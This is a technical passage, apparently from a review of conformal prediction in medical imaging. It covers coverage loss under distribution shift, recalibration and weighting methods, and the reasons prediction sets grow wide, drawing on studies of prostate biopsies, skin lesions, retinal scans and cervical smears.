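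If a new scanner makes tumours look less typical, their true labels are more likely to have high scores, and the old threshold excludes more of them. Coverage is then the share of new patients whose true label scores at or below the old threshold, and it has no guaranteed minimum. If the new images are easier to classify, coverage rises and the sets are larger than they need to be.

Two special cases are easier to repair than the general one. In covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but an image of a given appearance still has the same probability of each diagnosis. In label shift, the diseases become more or less common, but each disease still looks the same:

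covariate shift: p_new(x) ≠ p_cal(x), p_new(y | x) = p_cal(y | x)

label shift: p_new(y) ≠ p_cal(y), p_new(x | y) = p_cal(x | y)

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider label shift a reasonable assumption in medicine because diseases cause symptoms. A pandemic, for example, makes one disease far more common without changing its symptoms. A new scanner may satisfy neither label shift nor covariate shift. If it renders healthy tissue the way the old scanner rendered tumours, the same image now indicates a different diagnosis, which violates covariate shift, and the images of each disease have changed, which violates label shift.

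### Prostate biopsies from familiar and unfamiliar laboratories

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, tested conformal prediction on both familiar and unfamiliar slides. They took 7,788 biopsies from 1,192 men in a Stockholm screening trial and used 6,951 to train a system that detects and grades prostate cancer and 837 to calibrate it, with a separate threshold for each class. They then tested it on six other collections, which held 3,059 biopsies from 676 men.

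The first collection held 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners. Without conformal prediction, the system made 14 errors in telling cancer from benign tissue. With a 99.9% coverage target, the prediction sets left out the correct label only once, when a cancer was labelled benign, but 175 biopsies (22%) got both labels and would go to a pathologist.

The 99.9% coverage is not guaranteed, because that would take at least 999 calibration images per class, and there were only 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. With so few, the standard rule would have given both labels to every biopsy. The paper's rule omits the "+ 1" for the new image, so in effect its threshold for each class is the worst calibration score. This gives cancers an average coverage of 366/367, or 99.7%. The test had one miss among 354 cancers, as expected at that rate.

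Grading was much harder. The five-step ISUP scale describes how aggressive a prostate cancer looks, and pathologists often disagree about it. The researchers chose a 67% target because an expert panel had defined consensus as agreement by two thirds of its members. These are the results for the 354 cancers:

| Target | Single correct grade | Several grades, including the correct one | Empty set | Wrong |
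|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (system alone) | 67% | – | – | 33% |
| 67% | 49% | 20% | 3% | 28% |
| 80% | 37% | 43% | 2% | 18% |
| 85% for grade 1, 67% for the rest | 47% | 31% | 2% | 20% |

Raising the target from 67% to 80% removed 36 wrong answers but also left 42 fewer correct single-grade answers. The middle grades were affected most. At 80%, only 3 of the 31 grade 3 cancers got a single correct grade, and 22 got several grades. The mixed targets in the last row make use of the system's strong performance on grade 1, which made up almost half of the cancers.

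In a second collection, where 23 specialists had each graded the same 87 biopsies, the sets contained 65% of the individual grades when the target was 67% and 83% when it was 80%. Sets with more than one grade typically had two. The sets were therefore about as wide as the range of opinion among experts.

Coverage failed when the scanner or laboratory changed. To isolate the effect of the scanner, Olsson and colleagues took 449 slides that both of the trial's scanner models had digitised, trained the system on images from one model and tested it on the other. The sets met their coverage targets on the scanner used in training but not on the other one. They also missed their targets on 330 slides from another Stockholm laboratory with its own scanner, and on 1,220 slides from Stavanger in Norway, where different pathologists did the grading.

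The last collection held 179 biopsies with rare patterns, such as benign tissue that imitates cancer. The system alone got 44 of them wrong (25%). Conformal prediction with a 99.9% target made 3 errors (2%) and gave both labels to 143 biopsies (80%). All but two of the benign imitations got both labels, and those two got only "cancer". All 33 correct single answers were for cancers. For such tissue, the method prevented errors almost only by giving both labels, which left the diagnosis to a pathologist.

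### Detecting a change with a few dozen cases

Conformal p-values can reveal a loss of coverage. On exchangeable data, the p-value of the true label is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of missed cases matches the chosen error rate at every level, and a plot of that share against the error rate follows the diagonal. On unfamiliar data, too many true labels get small p-values and the curve rises above the diagonal.

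Olsson and colleagues compared the predictions on the calibration set with those on each new collection using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They drew random samples of increasing size and estimated that 49 slides were enough to detect the new scanner, 10 the other Stockholm laboratory and 12 Stavanger.

So few slides were enough because the changes were large. With 10 slides, the test reaches significance only if the two distributions are about 0.4 apart at some point, and with 49 slides, about 0.2. Detecting a subtler change would take hundreds of slides. Part of the difference may have come from the mix of patients. Benign biopsies made up 56% of the calibration set, 33% of the slides from the other Stockholm laboratory and 71% of those from Stavanger. A test on the system's outputs would detect this even if the images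 for each diagnosis looked the same.

With many cases, tests for shift can raise an alarm even when coverage holds. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied two standard tests to a range of prediction tasks using tabular data from the COVID-19 period. Both raised an alarm for every task, although actual coverage ranged from 12% to 100%, so they could not distinguish the tasks where coverage held from those where it collapsed.

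Checking coverage directly avoids this, but it needs labels. Suppose a hospital has the true diagnosis for 50 new patients and a 90% target. If coverage is still 90%, the prediction sets miss the true diagnosis for ten or more patients only about 2% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 75%, this happens about 84% of the time. The check is easy for a cancer that a biopsy confirms within days, but for an outcome such as survival after two years, it detects the drop two years late.

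### Small sets with low coverage

The sets often do not grow on unfamiliar images, although they did for the rare prostate tissue. Their size depends only on the network's outputs and the old threshold. If the network gives nearly all the probability to one wrong class for an image from a new scanner, the set contains only that class.

*Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* reports that a retinal-scan network calibrated at its original site covered only 75.4% of cases at another site. Its sets there averaged 1.04 diagnoses and 94.8% were singletons, which understated the network's uncertainty. After recalibration on 10% of the local images, coverage rose to 95.4%, the average set grew to 1.91 diagnoses and only 20.7% were singletons.

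An even more extreme example uses hospital records instead of images. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models of kidney disease risk on a different hospital population, and coverage fell to between 22% and 25% against a target of 90%. For two of the models, 99% to 100% of the sets were singletons, so about three in four patients got a single, wrong answer.

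Choosing a score that adapts to difficulty does not help much either. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, a network calibrated on one collection of retinal photographs met its 90% coverage target there with every score. On a collection from elsewhere, its coverage was 65.7% with LAC, 66.9% with RAPS, 71.0% with APS and 76.6% with an ordinal method. A second network lost less coverage but also missed the target in every configuration.

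Large sets can also fall short of the coverage target. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, calibrated general image-and-text models on one collection of skin images and tested them on two others, with a target of 95%. With one of the models, APS sets contained an average of 6.06 of the seven diagnoses but omitted the correct one in 15% of cases. Random sets of the same average size would have omitted it in about 13%.

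### Recalibrating on local images

The most dependable repair is to compute a new threshold from the scores of labelled local images, as Mehrtens and colleagues did for the new clinics in their tissue study. This restores the full guarantee without changing the network or the rank formula.

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* calibrated on 1,000 blood-cell images from an outside collection and tested on 1,000 others. Coverage was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% for targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. With the 95% target, 6.4% of the sets held two or more cell types, compared with none on the original collection.

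The same approach works for measurements. *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples* uses a small sample from the new site to move each end of the normal range that a quantile model has learned for an MRI measurement. The two ends move separately, as in the asymmetric form of CQR, so a 95% range with a 2.5% error rate at each end needs at least 39 local cases.

Recalibrating on local images requires labelling them, and the corrected threshold produces larger sets. With only a few dozen images, actual coverage can also differ noticeably from the target by chance, following the same Beta distribution as for any other calibration set. And a threshold calibrated on mixed local data can meet the target overall but miss it for some kinds of image. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) mixed 90%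 of tissue patches from a familiar hospital with 10% from an unfamiliar one. After calibration on this mixture, overall coverage met the 90% target, but coverage was well below 90% for the kind of patches the classifier often got wrong.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to use part of the local labels to train a second, small model that predicts whether the original classifier is right about a given image. If the classifier predicts "tumour" and the second model gives a 70% chance that this is correct, the method replaces the softmax values with 0.7 for tumour and 0.3 for normal tissue, then calibrates on the remaining local images. Coverage of the unreliable patches rose, while the sets stayed about as small as with ordinary calibration. Retraining the whole classifier on the few local images gave larger sets that did not separate easy patches from hard ones. They note that the second model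 is hard to train when labels are very scarce.

### Weighting scores by a density ratio

If labels are missing but unlabelled local images are plentiful, the calibration images can count unequally. Tibshirani and colleagues give each one a weight equal to how much more common such an image is in the new setting:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x)

For a new image x, calibration image i then has the share

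w(X_i) / (w(X_1) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)),

and the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the lowest score at which the shares, added up from the smallest score, reach 1 − alpha. These shares replace the 1/(n + 1) in the step of the proof that failed. If covariate shift is the only change and the weights are correct, coverage is again at least 1 − alpha.

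The 19 skin photographs in the worked example gave a threshold of 0.86 for a 90% target. Suppose that four of them, with scores of 0.56, 0.75, 0.86 and 0.94, are blurred, and that blurred photographs make up 20% of images at the calibration site but 60% at a new clinic. Each blurred photograph then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each sharp one gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

- For a new sharp photograph, the weights add up to 20 and the threshold rises to 0.94.
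- For a new blurred photograph, they add up to 22.5. All 19 calibration photographs together have 19.5 of this, or 87%, so no finite score reaches 90% and the set contains all eight classes.

In general, a finite threshold requires the calibration weights to add up to at least w(x) · (1/alpha − 1). The weights average about 1, so at a 90% target, an image 50 times more common in the new setting needs about 450 calibration images instead of 9. Unequal weights also make coverage vary more, as if the calibration set were smaller. The usual estimate of the effective size is (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 10 for these 19 photographs.

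The density ratio is unknown in practice, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration data from new data. If p̂(x) is the classifier's estimated probability that x is new, the weight is p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)). On measurements of aircraft wing noise with an artificial shift, ordinary intervals had 82.2% coverage against a target of 90%. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

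Wing noise has five input variables, whereas a 3D scan has millions of voxels. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, in *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images*, therefore trained the classifier on 64 numbers that the measuring network computes for each scan anyway. They estimated the volumes of three parts of brain tumours from MRI. Glioblastomas, an aggressive type, made up 30% of the calibration data and 82% of the new patients. The prediction was a volume, so the tumour type belongs to the input and the change counts as covariate shift. With a 90% target and 250 calibration patients, they found:

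| Tumour part | Ordinary: coverage | Width (mL) | Estimated weights: coverage | Width (mL) | Weights from true tumour type: coverage | Width (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead tissue | 80.2% | 6.2 | 88.9% | 12.4 | 89.5% | 13.0 |
| Swelling | 80.6% | 26.2 | 85.5% | 32.9 | 89.6% | 39.7 |
| Enhancing tumour | 81.3% | 7.0 | 86.2% | 8.6 | 87.3% | 9.0 |

Weighting recovered between about half and nine tenths of the lost coverage, and intervals for dead tissue doubled in width. Lambert and colleagues explain that weighting can only move the ends of the interval, since the estimated volume stays the same. The ordinary intervals had already widened on the new patients, from 4.1 to 6.2 mL for dead tissue, because the network gives wider ranges for some tumours. This widening was not enough to keep coverage at 90%.

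The method stops working when the shift is large. If the classifier can always distinguish old scans from new ones, as it can when a new scanner has a recognisable image style, p̂(x) approaches 1 and the weights grow without limit. Lambert and colleagues restrict p̂(x) to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weights at 99, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

### Weighting by disease frequency

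For label shift, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses the same method but weights each calibration image by its disease, with w(y) = p_new(y)/p_cal(y). If melanoma accounts for 10% of the calibration images and 30% of the new clinic's, each calibration image of melanoma gets a weight of 3. The true label of the new image is unknown, so the method calculates a separate threshold for each candidate disease, giving the infinite score that disease's weight.

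A clinic can take the new frequencies from its patient records, as Mehrtens and colleagues suggest, or estimate them from unlabelled images. Podkopaev and Ramdas estimate them using the classifier's known error rates. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of cancers and 10% of benign lesions as cancer, and it labels 26% of the new images as cancer. If c is the true share of cancers, then 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.26, so 20% of the new images show cancer. In their tests on simulated data and wine ratings, weights based on estimated frequencies restored most of the lost coverage but did slightly worse than weights based on the true ones.

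Separate thresholds for each disease also handle a change in the mix of patients, without weights. If coverage is at least 90% for every disease and images of each disease still look the same, overall coverage stays at 90% or more for any mix. This again requires enough calibration images of each disease.

Neither route is safe when its conditions fail. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, applied two models that predict two-year mortality in lung cancer to another group of 123 patients, 28 of whom had died. With a 90% coverage target, frequency weighting of the CT-based model gave the single answer "survives" for 84.5% of the patients who died, so overall coverage was at most about 81%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method depends strongly on its assumption that each outcome looks the same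 in both groups.

Separate thresholds brought that share down to about 2%, but 98% of all patients then did not get the single answer "survives" and would have gone to a doctor. This happened because there were too few deaths to calibrate on. A finite threshold needs at least nine deaths, and the 31 calibration patients included seven on average. A hospital with this death rate would need 55 labelled patients to have at least a 90% chance of getting nine.

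### Changes that no weight can repair

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, if images and diseases may change in any way, no rule can find the right threshold for every disease without new labels. A hospital without local labels therefore has to assume a particular kind of shift, which it cannot confirm from unlabelled images alone.

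Some methods aim to meet the target on new data by being cautious. Akhtar and Tanveer take a threshold from calibration images that resemble the new one and raise it for diseases that looked vulnerable in validation. Images unlike any the model has seen go to a doctor. On the two new skin collections, coverage of the worst-covered disease reached 95% with all four models. But the sets contained on average 6.71 of seven diagnoses on one collection and 4.99 of five on the other, and the method referred 13% and 32% of the images, respectively, to a doctor. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that calibration cannot separate diseases that the network's internal representation does not distinguish.

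An image may also show something that is not among the classifier's labels, and then every possible set is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, studied classifiers that distinguish two types of lung cancer. When slides of other cancers were included by mistake, the unmodified classifiers often assigned them to one of the two types. The researchers therefore screened slides before conformal prediction, using a network layer that measures how far a slide is from the training data. With this screening, mixing in 631 slides of other cancers did not change the error rates for lung cancer.

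## When the sets become too wide to be useful

Even at the hospital that supplied the calibration images, prediction sets can be too wide to help a doctor. Sometimes the cause is the score. On spine scans, for example, the ordinal CDF ranges averaged 3.44 of the four grades. Sets can still be wide with a good score when the coverage target is very strict, there are few classes, the calibration set is small, or experts disagree about the images.

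### A target far above the network's accuracy

Suppose the network's top answer is wrong for a share e of images, and the sets may miss the truth for a share alpha. Every non-empty set built from softmax values includes the top answer. If that answer is wrong, the set contains the truth only if it lists at least two classes. Sets of two or more classes must therefore make up at least

e − alpha

of all sets. The skin network of Mehrtens and colleagues was wrong for 22% of images, so it needs at least 12% of such sets at a 90% target and 21% at a 99% target.

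The share of sets with several labels is usually much higher than the minimum, because softmax values don't show exactly which answers are wrong. Papadopoulos's soil network was wrong in about 10% of cases, so at least 9% of its sets needed several labels to meet a 99% target. The actual share was 39%, and at least 73% of these sets were for images that the network had classified correctly.

A more accurate network gives smaller sets. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, trained eight networks on four collections of non-medical images. On the two collections where the networks differed noticeably in accuracy, the less accurate ones gave larger sets with LAC, APS and RAPS.

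### Two classes and a 90% target

Many medical questions have two possible answers, such as tumour or no tumour. A set can then contain one label, both labels or none. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that very different results meet the same 90% target:

| | Correct singletons | Wrong singletons | Both labels | Coverage | Share of singletons that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful classifier | 80% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 11% |
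| Useless classifier | 0% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

A set with both labels always contains the correct one, but it does not show whether the patient has a tumour. In the second row, nine in ten patients get this set, and the tenth gets a set without the correct label.

Coverage also does not control the accuracy of singletons. Mehrtens and colleagues criticise studies, including the prostate biopsy study by Olsson and colleagues, that keep only the singletons to raise a classifier's accuracy. Singletons are usually more accurate than other predictions because the network is more confident about those images, and a doctor could select them by confidence alone.

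With two classes, it is possible to calculate how many singletons are wrong. An empty set always misses the truth and a double set never does, so all other misses are wrong singletons. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the formula

share of singletons that are wrong = (miss rate − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

A hospital cannot set the error rate of its singleton sets in advance, but it can estimate that rate without new labels. If 1,000 scans at a 90% target give 20 empty sets, 600 singletons and 380 double sets, about 100 sets should miss the true label. These include the 20 empty sets, so about 80 of the 600 singletons, or 13%, are wrong. The actual miss rate depends on the calibration set. With 200 calibration images, it lies between about 7% and 14% in nine of ten calibrations, so the singleton error rate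 could be from 8% to 20%.

With two classes, the LAC score amounts to a cut-off on confidence, because the two softmax values add up to 1. If the threshold q is above 0.5, an image gets a singleton when its top value exceeds q and both labels otherwise. If q is below 0.5, an image gets an empty set when its top value is below 1 − q and a singleton otherwise. Every image gets a singleton only when q is 0.5, which happens when the chosen error rate equals the network's own. The tumour network of Mehrtens and colleagues classified 97.6% of tissue patches correctly, so LAC with a 90% target would give an empty set for at least 7.6% of them.

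*Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) compares conformal methods with ordinary confidence cut-offs in software that checks whether face photographs meet the rules for identity documents. When both approaches asked for a similar share of retakes, ordinary cut-offs tuned on the calibration data gave a false positive rate no higher than the conformal methods did. But separate conformal thresholds for each class control the share of faulty photographs the software catches, which ordinary cut-offs do not.

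If a hospital mainly wants accurate single answers, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification. It sets a confidence cut-off so that, with high probability, at least a chosen share of the answers above the cut-off are correct. The method can need many calibration images. In their tissue experiment, 1,000 patches were too few to guarantee any further gain in accuracy once the cut-off had rejected about 40% of patches.

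*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) proposes a check for users who keep the conformal sets. The users fix the thresholds, then count how many cases of each true class get each possible set in a separate labelled sample. The sample has to be separate because the thresholds already depend on the calibration cases. If 12 of 200 patients in this sample get a set containing a single, wrong label, the long-run rate of such errors is probably between about 3% and 10%.

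### Seven diagnoses merged into two

A longer list of classes does not help if the decision has only two outcomes. Mehrtens and colleagues merged the seven skin diagnoses their network could predict into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment. Any set with a diagnosis from each group then contained both benign and malignant, which made it uninformative. As they raised the coverage target, this happened to most sets, although many had excluded several of the seven diagnoses.

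For the ambiguous skin photograph in the section on scores, LAC returned a set containing melanoma and mole, excluding four of the six classes. Because one is malignant and the other benign, the set gives little help to a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy. A set of mole, seborrhoeic keratosis and dermatofibroma is larger but more useful, because all three are benign.

Merging the classes after calibration also makes the sets more cautious than necessary. A set that lists the wrong harmless diagnosis misses the exact label but still contains the merged label "benign", so coverage of the merged labels is higher than the target. A clinic that needs only the two groups can calibrate on the merged labels, which should leave fewer sets that contain both groups. This would not help with the ambiguous photograph, because the network gives 47% to the two cancers combined, 47% to the three harmless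 conditions combined and 6% to actinic keratosis.

### Too few calibration images

A calibration set below the minimum size puts every class in every set or, with separate thresholds, a rare disease in every patient's set.

Above this minimum, a small calibration set still makes intervals somewhat wider, because the threshold varies more and one unusually large error can raise it considerably. If a network's measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval based on thousands of calibration cases extends 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the estimate. With nine cases, the threshold is the largest of the nine errors, which averages 1.83 standard deviations, so the intervals are about 12% wider on average, with the same average coverage.

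Labelling more images solves this problem without any change to the network.

### Cervical smears read by four experts

Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, studied prediction sets on images that experts find hard to classify. They used cervical smears from 294 women at a hospital in rural Kenya. An AI model selected up to 24 small image tiles per slide, and six experts labelled them. The researchers kept tiles on which at least two experts agreed and sorted them into four classes: normal, low-grade changes, high-grade changes and artefacts.

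They trained three networks on 3,360 tiles and calibrated them on 1,441, using the majority label. The test set had 438 tiles from 25 other slides, all labelled by the same four experts. The experts often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.32. Given the mix of classes in the test set, two experts agreed on roughly 60% of tiles on average.

The table shows the range across the three networks:

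| Target | LAC: coverage | Mean size | APS: coverage | Mean size | RAPS: coverage | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68–71% | 0.92–0.95 | 86–89% | 1.44–1.55 | 89–93% | 1.54–1.82 |
| 85% | 75–79% | 1.06–1.14 | 89–92% | 1.57–1.69 | 89–92% | 1.56–1.70 |
| 90% | 81–86% | 1.25–1.46 | 91–94% | 1.71–1.93 | 92–94% | 1.71–2.02 |
| 95% | 89–93% | 1.60–1.85 | 94–96% | 2.08–2.27 | 97–98% | 2.21–2.47 |

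At a 95% coverage target, APS and RAPS sets contained more than two of the four classes on average. LAC's sets were smaller, mostly because they left out the true class more often. With an 18-layer network, LAC and APS sets were nearly the same size at 92% coverage, averaging 1.69 and 1.67 classes.

LAC's coverage fell below its target at every level, by 2 to 6 percentage points at 95% and by 9 to 12 points at 80%. Hagos and colleagues do not explain why. Random choice of the 1,441 calibration tiles would account for only a point or two.

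A different mix of classes explains at most part of the gap. High-grade changes made up 3.6% of calibration tiles and 8.9% of test tiles, and artefacts were also more common in the test set. Even if LAC had missed every tile in these two classes and covered all the others, the change in the mix would have lowered coverage by only about 8 points.

The test tiles may also have been harder. Four experts labelled each test tile, compared with an average of about three per tile overall. A tile labelled by two experts qualifies only if they agree, whereas a tile labelled by four can qualify with a 2–1–1 split. The 438 test tiles come from only 25 slides, so the measured coverage is less certain than it would be if the tiles were independent. All three networks were tested on the same tiles, so their similar shortfalls are not independent evidence.

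The training and calibration tiles may also have come from the same slides. According to the paper, no slide appears in more than one set, but each of the four classes divides almost exactly 70 to 30 between training and calibration. A random split of individual tiles within each class would produce this pattern, while a split of whole slides rarely would. If the two sets shared slides, the networks were probably more confident on the calibration tiles than on new slides, which would make the threshold too strict. The effect may have been small, because the researchers trained only the networks' classifier heads.

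APS with a 50-layer network covered 94% of tiles at the 95% target. All other APS and RAPS results reached their targets, but this does not rule out a problem with the calibration data. This is because the study's versions of both methods include the class that takes the total past the threshold, which raises coverage. Repeatedly splitting the 25 test slides at random, then calibrating on one part and testing on the other, would show whether the difference between the calibration and test slides caused the shortfall.

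Hagos and colleagues also compared each prediction set with the labels that the four experts had given the same tile. The two matched exactly for about a third of tiles. LAC tended to leave out labels that experts had given, and RAPS tended to add labels that no expert had given. With the 18-layer network and a 95% target, the study reports that the number of classes in the APS set equaled the number of distinct expert labels for 93% of tiles, but the set matched those labels exactly for only 29% of tiles.

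This does not violate the guarantee, which covers only the majority label. But a doctor should not read the set as a list of the diagnoses that colleagues would consider. Outside medicine, even the size of the set may be a poor guide to how much people disagree. Hagos and Lundström found mostly weak correlations between set size and the number of different labels that people gave to everyday photographs, aerial images and faces.

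The sets also did not reliably grow for unfamiliar images. Only the 50-layer network gave larger sets when Hagos and colleagues added noise to the test tiles, and only the third network, EfficientNet-B0, did so for images of bone marrow cells. They conclude that the response depends on the network and not on the conformal method.

### Why disagreement puts a floor under set size

Even a perfect network cannot give small sets if the images do not determine the label. Suppose that, for every image, three of four experts choose one label and the fourth chooses another, and that these shares are the true probabilities. Sets with only the more likely label have 75% coverage. To reach 90%, 60% of the sets have to include the second label as well, because 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.90. The average set then has at least 1.6 labels. The same calculation gives these minimum sizes for other splits:

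| Experts' split on every image | Smallest mean size at 90% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3–1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2–2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2–1–1 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 1–1–1–1 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

In the last row, a perfect network does no better than random noise would on a four-class problem.

A general formula gives a floor when some images are clear and others ambiguous. Gao and colleagues derive it with Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) also applies to prediction sets. For an error rate below one half, and counting empty sets as size one, it reads

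mean size ≥ exp(H(Y|X) − h(alpha) − alpha · log(K − 1)),

where h(alpha) = −alpha · log(alpha) − (1 − alpha) · log(1 − alpha). If the exponent is negative, the floor is one class. H(Y|X) is the entropy of the label given the image, a measure of the uncertainty that remains after seeing the image. For an even split between two of four classes, H(Y|X) is log 2, or 0.69, and the floor at a 90% target is about 1.3. The direct calculation gives 1.8, so the formula is cautious, but it holds for any mix of images.

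Only more information about the patient, such as a second view or a biopsy, can lower this floor. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, compare sets built with and without extra information, such as the fine detail missing from a low-resolution image. They prove that the extra information does not enlarge the sets on average, apart from errors in the model and in calibration.

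Experts disagree about many kinds of medical image. *Beyond Performance Metrics* (2026) cites kappa values of 0.34 to 0.42 for the Fazekas scale, which grades changes in the brain's white matter. In Olsson and colleagues' study of prostate biopsies, the prediction sets were about as wide as the range of expert opinion.

Most studies replace several expert opinions with the majority label before calibrating, which hides the disagreement. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, using 1,949 skin cases with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked diagnoses for each case. The researchers counted a first choice as 1 and a second choice as 1/2, then divided by the total to get each diagnosis's share, called its plausibility.

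Suppose one dermatologist lists melanoma and then mole, another lists only melanoma, and a third lists only mole. If a first-place diagnosis earns 1 point and a second-place diagnosis earns half a point, melanoma gets 2 points and mole gets 1.5, so their shares are 57% and 43%. A set containing only melanoma is correct by the majority label, which is melanoma, but it covers only 57% of the experts' opinions.

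With a target of 73%, sets calibrated on majority labels covered 62% of the plausibility on average. Stutz and colleagues propose Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which keeps the disagreement in the calibration data:

1. For each calibration case, draw several labels at random according to the plausibilities, for example ten.
2. Score each drawn label as if it were the true one.
3. Compute the threshold from all these scores together, with a small correction to the rank.

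This brought coverage up to 73%, but the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. With several label draws per case, the proof guarantees only 1 − 2 · alpha coverage, which is 46% for a 73% target, because repeated copies of one case are not exchangeable with a new case. Drawing only one label per case restores the usual guarantee but makes coverage vary more. A version that sets aside some calibration cases for a correction gets close to the full guarantee.

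These guarantees concern expert opinion, and experts can all be wrong. They also depend on how the experts record their doubts. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) reports that unsure annotators tended to choose the same one of two galaxy types, so their labels looked unanimous and the sets were too narrow to meet the coverage guarantee.

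Majority labels also leave out some of the hardest cases. The Digital Pathology Association's *Conformal predictions address diagnostic ambiguity to improve dermatopathology lesion classification* (2026) describes a tool that returns at most three of 17 possible classes for each skin biopsy. Five pathologists labelled 519 test cases and reached a consensus on 407. The sets contained the consensus label for 89.8% of these, a figure that excludes the other 112 cases.

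The tool did capture some of the disagreement. In 56 cases where the pathologists split three to two, the sets included 64.3% of the minority labels. Three classes chosen at random would include a given label less than 20% of the time.

### A wide set as a correct report of ignorance

The best argument for wide sets is that some images fit several diagnoses. A short list is then misleading, and a doctor is better off seeing that the image does not settle the question. In one skin case that Stutz and colleagues describe, the experts had named melanoma as a possible diagnosis, but the set calibrated on majority labels left it out. Octadion and colleagues had to accept slightly larger sets to cover ambiguous images better.

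Wide sets can also be a useful warning to a hospital about the system. If most patients get both labels at a 95% coverage target, the classifier cannot support decisions at that level, and a single label with a high softmax value would have hidden this. Lowering the target would make the sets smaller without improving the classifier.

A doctor cannot tell from a wide set alone why it is wide, because an ambiguous image, a weak network and a small calibration set can all produce the same list. In her blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman warns against reading the sets as measures of uncertainty for an individual patient. She also cautions against rejecting all conformal methods because of weaknesses in the simplest version.

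A hospital can investigate why some sets are wide by asking several experts to label a sample of the images that got them. If the experts disagree about an image, the patient may need another test. If they all give the same label, the image is probably clear enough, and a better network or more calibration data could shrink the set.

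## Methods that make the sets smaller

When experts agree about an image but its prediction set is still wide, a better method may shrink the set. Tuning RAPS for size, changing the temperature, and adapting a vision-language model to unlabelled images can each reduce set size in some cases. Other methods change the threshold, the input image, the training, the error rate or the score. A smaller average set is useful only if coverage does not fall for hard images or rare classes. A more accurate network might also have achieved the same reduction.

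### A threshold predicted for each image

APS uses the same threshold for every image. Hirsch and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformalized Learning of a Prediction Set*, train a second network to predict a threshold for each image:

1. Take labelled images that the classifier did not train on, and compute the APS score of each true class.
2. Train a small network to predict this score from the classifier's internal representation of the image, without the label.
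3. On separate calibration images, subtract the predicted score from the actual one. The 90% quantile of these differences is the correction.
4. For a new image, add the correction to the predicted score, and list classes from the most probable downward until their softmax values reach that total.

The coverage guarantee still holds because the second network is frozen before calibration, so the difference in step 3 is an ordinary nonconformity score. Hirsch and Goldberger compute one correction for images whose top softmax value is above the coverage target and another for the rest.

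They tested the method on OrganAMNIST and on TissueMNIST, which has eight types of kidney cell. The strongest existing method in their comparison was RAPS with randomisation:

| Collection | Target | RAPS: mean size | Coverage | Learned threshold: mean size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | 90% | 2.26 | 90.0% | 2.25 | 93.5% |
| OrganAMNIST | 95% | 2.98 | 95.0% | 2.82 | 96.4% |
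| TissueMNIST | 90% | 2.32 | 89.8% | 2.21 | 90.6% |
| TissueMNIST | 95% | 2.94 | 94.8% | 2.76 | 95.3% |

In three of the four comparisons, the sets were about 5% to 6% smaller and coverage was slightly higher. In the first row, set size hardly changed and coverage was well above the target. This is likely because the sets always include the top class, which is right far more than 90% of the time when the network is confident. The study does not report coverage for each class or for hard images.

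The second network needed about 19,400 labelled images for OrganAMNIST and 56,700 for TissueMNIST. A hospital with that many could retrain the classifier instead, but the study did not try this. The random split could also put images from one CT scan on both sides, so the gain on OrganAMNIST may be smaller for new patients.

The comparison also omits LAC, which usually gives the smallest sets. On OrganAMNIST, Octadion and colleagues' network met a 90% coverage target with its top answer alone, while the sets here averaged more than two organs. A simpler score might therefore have shrunk the sets far more than the learned threshold did.

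### Averaging over altered copies of an image

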